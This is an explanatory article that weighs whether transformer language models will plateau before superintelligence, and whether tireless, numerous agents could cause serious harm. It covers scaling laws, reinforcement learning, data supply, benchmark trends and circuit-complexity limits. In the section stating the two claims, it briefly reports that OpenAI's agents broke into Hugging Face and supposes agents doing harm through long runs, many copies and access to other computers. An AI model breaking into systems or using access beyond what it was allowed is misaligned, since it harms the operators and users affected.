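# Whether large language models can reach superintelligence, and whether persistence alone can make them dangerous

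## The plateau claim and the persistence claim

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous amounts of text, then train them further to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Most leading models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. As the models have improved, two claims about them have become common in debates over AI.

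The plateau claim is that language models built on the transformer will stop improving before they reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best humans in almost every kind of cognitive work. The persistence claim is that AI agents about as capable as today's can do serious harm because they never tire, work in large numbers, and run for as long as someone pays for the computers. People often argue about both claims at once, and so treat doubts about superintelligence as reasons not to worry about harm.

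### How a transformer predicts text

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes, so a model that predicts single tokens also assigns probabilities to entire texts.

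Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the computation by following one token through the network. The network converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes its general meaning and its position. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each earlier one. The more closely an earlier token's key matches the query, the more of its value the layer adds to the current vector. For example, the vector for "bank" might at first suggest a financial institution, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier, attention shifts it towards a riverbank. The other layer, a multi-layer perceptron, works on one token's vector at a time. It combines the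 information attention has gathered and adds associations stored in the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

Each layer adds its result to the vector and passes the sum on. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), where *h* is the vector and ℓ counts the blocks from 1 to *L*:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{perceptron}}$$

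$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

In the second line, LN rescales the final vector, the matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Designers fix *L* when they build the network, so each token passes through the same number of blocks whether the question is hard or easy.

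### What the stages of training add

Pretraining is the first stage of training and was the largest for most of the technology's history. The model predicts the next token across a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge that continues text the way its training text tends to continue, including human mistakes.

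Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to produce correct results rather than likely text. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic checker, such as a test suite for code, marks each attempt right or wrong. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each attempt against the others for the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the approach as the dominant way of training reasoning models after pretraining, and as most effective in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Because a solution can earn the reward even if no human has written it, a model trained this way can in principle surpass the people whose text it learned from.

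Researchers dispute how much it does so in practice. They measure the gain with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when *k* is large, which suggests that the training mainly brings out solutions the base model could already find. One theoretical reason to expect this is that training has nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a correct solution and so never earns a reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments for the opposite view, in which training improves small steps that the model could already sometimes manage, and the improved steps combine into chains of reasoning absent from the base model.

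Arithmetic partly reconciles the two findings. If a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it succeeds about six times in ten. Whether that counts as a new ability or an old one made reliable is partly a matter of definition, but the higher success rate makes a large difference to anyone who needs the proof.

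The dispute bears on the plateau claim because an argument that covers only pretraining now covers less of the system than it used to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that the training stages after general pretraining have started to match or overtake it in compute use.

### Chain of thought and agents

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It lets the model carry out more steps in sequence than its fixed number of blocks would otherwise allow. A network with 100 blocks that answers in a single token runs 100 blocks in sequence. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of working, each token passes through all 100 blocks and then becomes input for the next, so the longest possible sequence grows to around 100,000 blocks. Computation used while a model works on a task is called run-time compute. The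 *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to run-time compute and later-stage training, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining.

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools and memory. A surrounding program, which developers call scaffolding, gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Notes saved to files serve as memory once the text grows too long for the model to process at once. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished, or until a person or a spending limit stops it.

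An agent's persistence comes from this loop. The same model that answers a question in two seconds can work on a task for two weeks, and an operator can start a thousand copies as easily as one. But errors can pile up over such a run, and an agent that loses track of its task gains little from more time.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He divided it into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises:

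- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds organised together, and is strongest on work that divides into parallel parts.
- A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

Working faster and adding more workers have different effects. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also have to spend effort on communication.

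The persistence claim is about agents that think no better than a capable person but work quickly, for long stretches and in large numbers. The plateau claim is mostly about how well models think. Most people who expect language models to level off mean that the models will never think better than the best human minds, and they can accept that the models already read and write faster than anyone.

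Bostrom held that each of his forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast or numerous enough group of researchers could design a better mind. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. They also set a high bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by contrast, excluded companies and the scientific community from the definition.

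A limit on the capability of individual models therefore rules out superintelligence only if many models working together cannot reach it either. It is unsettled whether they can. Human organisations benefit from the variety of their members, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far a collective of near-identical language models would show the same benefit.

### The claims stated exactly

The plateau claim is that no system in a given family of designs can reach superintelligence, however much data, computing power and training its builders supply. A single system that did so would refute the claim. The failures of any one model support it only weakly, because a later model in the same family may succeed. Defenders of the claim therefore need an argument that covers the whole family, such as a mathematical limit or a trend that flattens. In a milder version of the claim, progress stops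 because money or data runs out. This would not be a limit in principle, and a cheaper chip or a new source of data could end the plateau.

The persistence claim is that, in some realistic deployment, agents about as capable as those of late 2026 cause serious harm if they have enough running time, copies and access to other computers. One clear case would establish the claim, provided that the harm depended on the running time and the number of agents. If a single agent broke into a bank in ten minutes, that would be evidence of its skill and wouldn't support the claim.

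The word "serious" is also imprecise, since it covers harms ranging from a costly break-in to a disaster that kills millions. Proof that agents can cause the first does not establish that they can cause the second. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but this is direct evidence only for the lower end of that range.

All four combinations of the two claims are consistent:

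| | Persistence claim true | Persistence claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateau claim true** | Language models never become superintelligent, but agents of present ability can do serious harm. | Language models level off short of superintelligence, and agents of present ability do no serious harm however long they run. |
| **Plateau claim false** | Agents of present ability can do serious harm, and later language models can become superintelligent. | Agents of present ability do no serious harm, but later language models can become superintelligent. |

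Even the top right cell does not guarantee safety. Models could improve a lot before they level off, and agents at that higher level might be dangerous even if today's are not.

The computer scientist Cal Newport sits close to the top left. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he denies that scaling language models will produce superintelligence but treats the harm from reckless experiments with agents as real. Many other sceptics do not belong in the top row. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Williams describes a "responsible" scepticism whose strongest arguments concern speed and scale. On this view, AI will still improve itself and reach superintelligence, but the improvement will be slower, and the superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, than enthusiasts expect. A person can hold this view and still reject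 the plateau claim.

### What counts as the architecture

The plateau claim is about a family of designs whose boundary is hard to draw, partly because developers don't always disclose their models' architectures. Beckmann and Queloz note that OpenAI documented the transformer design of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Google has documented that its Gemini models use the transformer design, and Beckmann and Queloz infer from Anthropic's research papers that Claude does too. Outsiders who predict the limits of "the architecture" are therefore partly guessing what it is.

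The products also contain much more than a text predictor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other software. Genewein and colleagues describe the current approach as a large transformer trained with pretraining and reinforcement learning, which also uses extra computation, document retrieval and tools while it runs. They report a fairly broad consensus that this approach will not reach even the level of a median human across most cognitive tasks. That consensus strongly supports a plateau only for the approach as it stands. The same passage lists the capabilities it lacks, including much longer working memory and the ability to keep learning after training, and describes a large research community working to add them.

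Genewein and colleagues class such additions as evolutions of the current approach. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as wholly new architectures or the explicit world models (internal models that predict the effects of actions) that the AI researcher Yann LeCun wants to build on. Others could draw the line differently. If a laboratory added continual learning to a transformer and the result surpassed every human expert, critics of the plateau claim would call it refuted, while its defenders would say that the old design had needed replacing after all. Unless the defenders say beforehand which changes would take a system outside the family, no result could count against the claim.

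A limit on text prediction alone is also much easier to defend than a limit on the whole system. A model that cannot multiply two thirty-digit numbers without tools can write one line of code that does it. A model that finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts becomes a dependable source of proofs when a checker rejects the other 999, as long as someone pays for the attempts. Extending the limit to the whole system requires showing that tools, checkers and repeated attempts cannot make up for what the predictor lacks. This is hard to show for mathematics and programming, but easier for work such as long-range planning or scientific judgement, where the only available check may be another opinion from the same model.

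## Scaling laws and the forecasts of a plateau

Researchers have measured something close to a limit, but only for text prediction. They train many models of different sizes, record how well each one predicts text, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The most widely used scaling law has diminishing returns built in, and many forecasts that language models will level off are based on it.

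### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best way to split a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final results:

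$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- *L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
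- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will go on.
- *A*/*N<sup>a</sup>* is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size, even with perfect training.
- *B*/*D<sup>b</sup>* is the extra loss that comes from stopping after a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text.

The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. At a loss of 1.69, a predictor typically gives the right token a probability of about 18%.

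Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with the same amount of computation, a bigger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Developers had previously used most additional computing power to make models bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation. After this result, developers needed much more text.

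The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a chart and refitted the formula, finding *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The correction reduces the estimated gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor *E* from about 0.25 to about 0.16, which leaves less room for improvement.

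### Why the returns diminish

With the original exponent for size, 0.34, increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the size term by 10<sup>−0.34</sup>, which reduces it to about 46% of its previous value. Another tenfold increase reduces it to about 21% of its starting value. Each increase shrinks the term by the same proportion, but the reduction is smaller than the one before and requires adding ten times as many parameters.

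The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten at each step, so each step requires 100 times as much compute. It uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
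| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.831 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088, the next by 0.039 and the last by 0.017. No amount of compute takes it below 1.817. The lower rows are also less certain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula fits the runs it was based on well, but predicts larger runs less accurately the more their compute exceeds that of the original runs.

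### What the loss leaves out

A model's abilities can improve a lot while its loss barely falls, so a flattening loss curve does not settle the plateau claim. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is sound. If a better model raises its probability for that token from 1% to 90%, its loss on that token falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. That is a twentieth of the first step in the table, yet the model now nearly always gets the decisive token right, when before it nearly always got it wrong. The formula does not predict which abilities such small improvements contain, or when they appear.

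In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented this disagreement as a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic points out that models already predict text better than people do, so a lower loss need not mean more general ability. The believer answers that predicting the next paragraph of a physics textbook requires some grasp of physics, and that scores on a broad range of tests have risen with scale. Patel thought that a model that reached the floor of the loss curve could automate most intellectual work. On that view, scaling could bring diminishing returns all the way to the floor and still produce an enormously capable model.

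The formula also covers pretraining only. Reinforcement learning and run-time compute do not appear in it, so it cannot predict what they add.

### The stock of human text

The last row of the table requires 1,400 trillion training tokens, which is probably more usable text than the public web holds. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised with data up to 2024) estimates that search engines index about 250 billion web pages containing roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to train on, but a model can learn from the same text several times before repetition stops helping. Adjusting for both gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

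The largest training sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they reach 400 trillion in roughly four years. The median forecast is that developers will use up the stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. They could run out sooner because many "overtrain" their models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text costs less to run, which matters more to a company with millions of users. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward by about a year.

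Villalobos and colleagues did not expect a plateau, although their forecast is often cited as a reason to expect one. They thought developers would probably find a way around the shortage. Using private messages and social media would delay it by only about a year and a half and would violate people's privacy. Text written by models looked more promising, especially in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the results and discard errors. In other fields the evidence was mixed, and models trained repeatedly on their own output could produce text less and less like human writing.

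Patel's sceptic was more pessimistic about the same shortage. Extrapolating from scaling laws, he argued that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10<sup>35</sup> arithmetic operations of training and 100,000 times more data than existed. He added that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. His estimate of the training required has proved far too high. Language models were writing original mathematics papers by the autumn of 2026, and the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies do not disclose every run, but no undisclosed run could plausibly be 200 million times larger.

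### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The idea of a plateau spread widely in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it only a little better than GPT-4.

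A year later Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He was arguing that new ideas had become the bottleneck, so progress could still be fast if researchers find them. In the same article, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position, putting the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

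Many academics were more doubtful. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them from universities. About 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means human-level ability across most intellectual work. These respondents presumably doubted that scaling would produce superintelligence too, since that is a higher bar. But "current approaches" is vague. The first reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, were only months old, and some respondents may have been thinking only of larger versions of earlier models. Most respondents also did not work on the largest models.

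In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. He found that accuracy rose only about half as steeply with reinforcement-learning compute as with run-time compute, when both are on a logarithmic scale. A gain that takes 100 times the run-time compute would therefore take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Companies could afford the early increases because they started from a very small amount. Once this stage costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase greatly raises the total cost. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training have now begun to match pretraining in compute, so if Ord is right, the cheap gains should be running out about now.

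Public opinion kept changing. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the models had "already saturated the chat use case", and EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) took this as a possible sign that language models were near their limits. This is weak evidence, because a model that is already good enough for casual conversation can still be improving at mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his forecasts for 2026, wrote that faith in scaling as a route to AGI had dissipated. Within months, according to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, many experts were predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

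### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Checking these forecasts against events requires a measure that works across several years. Single tests are poor for this, because models soon get nearly everything right and the test can no longer tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It borrows a method from school examinations, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

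$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - H)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *H* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's program estimates all three together from the scores alone. It can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the original version of the method.

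Epoch arbitrarily fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful. A gain of 14 points would take a model from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test with a steep slope, but only from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a shallower slope.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored a record 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached only 167 by then.

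The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks set well-defined tasks with answers that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported a test of six models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index. The index also has no score that corresponds to the best human expert, let alone to superintelligence, so it cannot show how far away either is.

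### How one forecast has done

Most plateau forecasts are too vague to check. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, posted in March 2025, is more specific. He expected steady but steeply diminishing returns, useful tools by the 2030s, and no AGI from any method then known.

| Prediction | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4. | On the Epoch index, GPT-5 gained 12.4 points and GPT-4.5 had gained 11.4. | Wrong on this measure |
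| Models will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though it might take years. | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the three easier tiers in December 2025. | Too optimistic about AI, with a wide hedge |
| Much longer chains of thought probably will not lead to mathematics "being solved". | AI systems proved several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026. | Looking wrong, though "solved" has no clear test |
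| Reports of models innovating on their own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. | Computers checked several of those proofs line by line. | Wrong in mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to check. | The best models still fell short on Epoch's own office work. | Open, with some support |
| AGI will need a different approach, probably found in the 2030s. | The date has not arrived. | Open |

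The GPT-5 result is closer than it looks, because the uncertainty on each older score is several points. Ruthenis's forecast missed more clearly on pace. GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, but GPT-5 followed just over five months later. Ruthenis could reply that he had predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" and had warned that OpenAI would put the GPT-5 name on a combination of existing products instead of a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. The second point is a good one, because he attached the names GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to models with around 1,000 and 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the largest known training run used only about ten times the 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that Villalobos and colleagues cite for GPT-4. His forecast about enormous pretraining runs is still untested, because companies improved their models in other ways.

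The mathematical results are harder for Ruthenis to set aside. A correct proof of an open conjecture cannot be an artefact of a badly designed benchmark, and the answer was not in the training data. In *A Bear Case*, he wrote that if mathematics were solved, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. Plenty of mathematics remains unsolved, but by his own standard, the results so far make those predictions much less secure.

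### Pretraining, the whole method and the supply of chips

Much of the argument about a plateau comes from people using the word for different things. Some mean that larger pretraining runs improve models less than they used to, and the evidence for this is fairly good. While companies relied mainly on pretraining, the index rose by only 6 points a year. Reinforcement learning brought a faster gain at the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, scored 140 less than a month later. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 13 months.

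But 6 points a year is still progress. The series ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after which companies put most of their effort into reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of what a much larger pretraining run would achieve today. Reinforcement learning still starts from a pretrained model.

The plateau claim requires the whole method, meaning pretraining, reinforcement learning and run-time compute together, to level off. The index shows no sign of this up to November 2026. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Ord's argument could still prove right, because companies have been paying for these gains with fast-growing budgets, and scores can rise steadily even if each point costs more than the last. So far, though, the people who forecast a general levelling-off in 2024 and 2025 have been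 wrong about the timing.

The remaining possibility is that the method keeps working but companies can no longer afford to scale it up. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chip supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

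Training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. At those two rates, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power doubles every year, so a run that used 1% of it would need all of it in less than seven years. Companies can keep this up for some time because most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. After that, training runs could keep growing at the same rate only if the whole build-out sped up, and spending on it is already close to $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page included a projection that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations within months. They would then have to borrow or raise money to keep building at that pace.

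If training compute grew only as fast as the chip supply, the hundredfold increase from one row of the loss table to the next would take about five years instead of three. Progress would slow but not stop, and better algorithms could make up part of the difference. The number of agents that companies can run would also keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

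## Step-by-step reasoning in proofs and in the Tower of Hanoi test

A mathematical proof could support the plateau claim better than any trend, because it would also cover models that nobody has built yet. Researchers have proved several limits on transformers. They have also given reasoning models puzzles that take hundreds of moves to solve, and some researchers concluded from the failures that the models do not really reason. Both lines of work concern whether a system that computes in short steps can carry out a long calculation without making a mistake.

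### What one pass can compute

The best-known limit applies to a transformer that answers without writing any intermediate text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Computer scientists define this class by circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate in a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on the input 110011, which contains four ones. Circuits for longer inputs may have more gates, as long as the number grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. But the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same for every input length.

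A transformer fits this description because it processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, through a fixed number of blocks. The proof also assumes that if the input has *n* tokens, each number inside the network can have only about log *n* bits, enough to record a token's position but far too few to store the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything had assumed infinitely precise numbers.

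Tracking swapped objects illustrates the limit. Suppose that five boxes hold five different objects, and someone makes *n* swaps, each exchanging the contents of two boxes. A person would update the arrangement after each swap, which takes *n* steps in sequence. A parallel machine can finish in fewer rounds by combining swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then merging the results in the same way. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of *n*, but any fixed number is too few once *n* is large enough.

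Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length define a larger class, NC<sup>1</sup>, and tracking five objects is one of its hardest problems. A fixed-depth circuit that solved it could be used to build fixed-depth circuits for every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuit exists (TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>), but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that one pass stays within TC<sup>0</sup> does not need this assumption, but the further conclusion that one pass cannot track the five objects depends on it.

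Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs. If each round of merging took five blocks, a network with 100 blocks could in principle track a million swaps in one pass. So the theorem does not rule out success on inputs of practical length, although training may not produce the right weights.

Training does seem to fail in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with small transformers (275 million parameters) trained on series of 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables. When the updates included swaps, the transformers did not fully learn the task even at the lengths they had trained on. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a state forward from token to token, learned those lengths perfectly, and one version also worked on series about ten times longer.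 Networks that mixed the two designs did about as well as Gated DeltaNet alone, so developers could reduce this weakness without giving up attention.

### The unproved assumption in 2026

AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI's October index of results, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles mentions a separation of the two classes. In late November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described several new lower bounds, which are proofs that a problem needs at least a certain amount of computation, but this separation was not among them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from the same month, still treats it as an assumption.

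One of November's results was a proof by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, such as P and NP, and that its algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

A stricter model of the transformer has a limit that depends on no unproved assumption and would remain even if TC<sup>0</sup> = NC<sup>1</sup>. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, regardless of input length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that transformers with constant precision, and with rounding after every operation, stay within AC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits in this smaller class have fixed depth and cannot count. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits cannot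 tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. This is the same problem as tracking two objects that repeatedly swap places, so a one-pass model of this kind fails on long inputs even when there are only two objects.

### What chain of thought adds

All these proofs assume that the model answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in their 2022 paper that a model that conditions on its own earlier output falls outside their setup. Their 2023 paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, covers that case and shows that a transformer's power depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write before answering.

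| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with a working memory of about log *n* bits |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the five objects |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It includes sorting, arithmetic, solving linear equations and finding the shortest route between two points. The general result compares a transformer that writes *t* intermediate tokens with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

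$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine solves in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) is the set that some transformer solves with about *t* intermediate tokens. The tilde means that the right-hand side omits logarithmic factors. The left-hand part means that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in about *t* steps, a transformer can solve it by writing about *t* tokens.

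To prove it, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that simulates the machine. Each token records one step, including what the machine wrote in its memory and which way it moved. The attention layer determines a memory cell's current contents by finding the last token that records a write to that cell. This requires matching cell numbers exactly, so the construction turns each number into a vector so that the product of two vectors is 1 only when their numbers are equal.

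In the boxes example, the model writes down the arrangement after every swap. Each new line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so a shallow network can produce it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports a test on rearrangements of five objects. Without the intermediate arrangements, the transformers answered correctly about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options.

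The positive result assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be enormous, and Merrill and Sabharwal call such long runs of a large model "likely intractable in practice". But these are limits of training and money. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that a transformer with no bound on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

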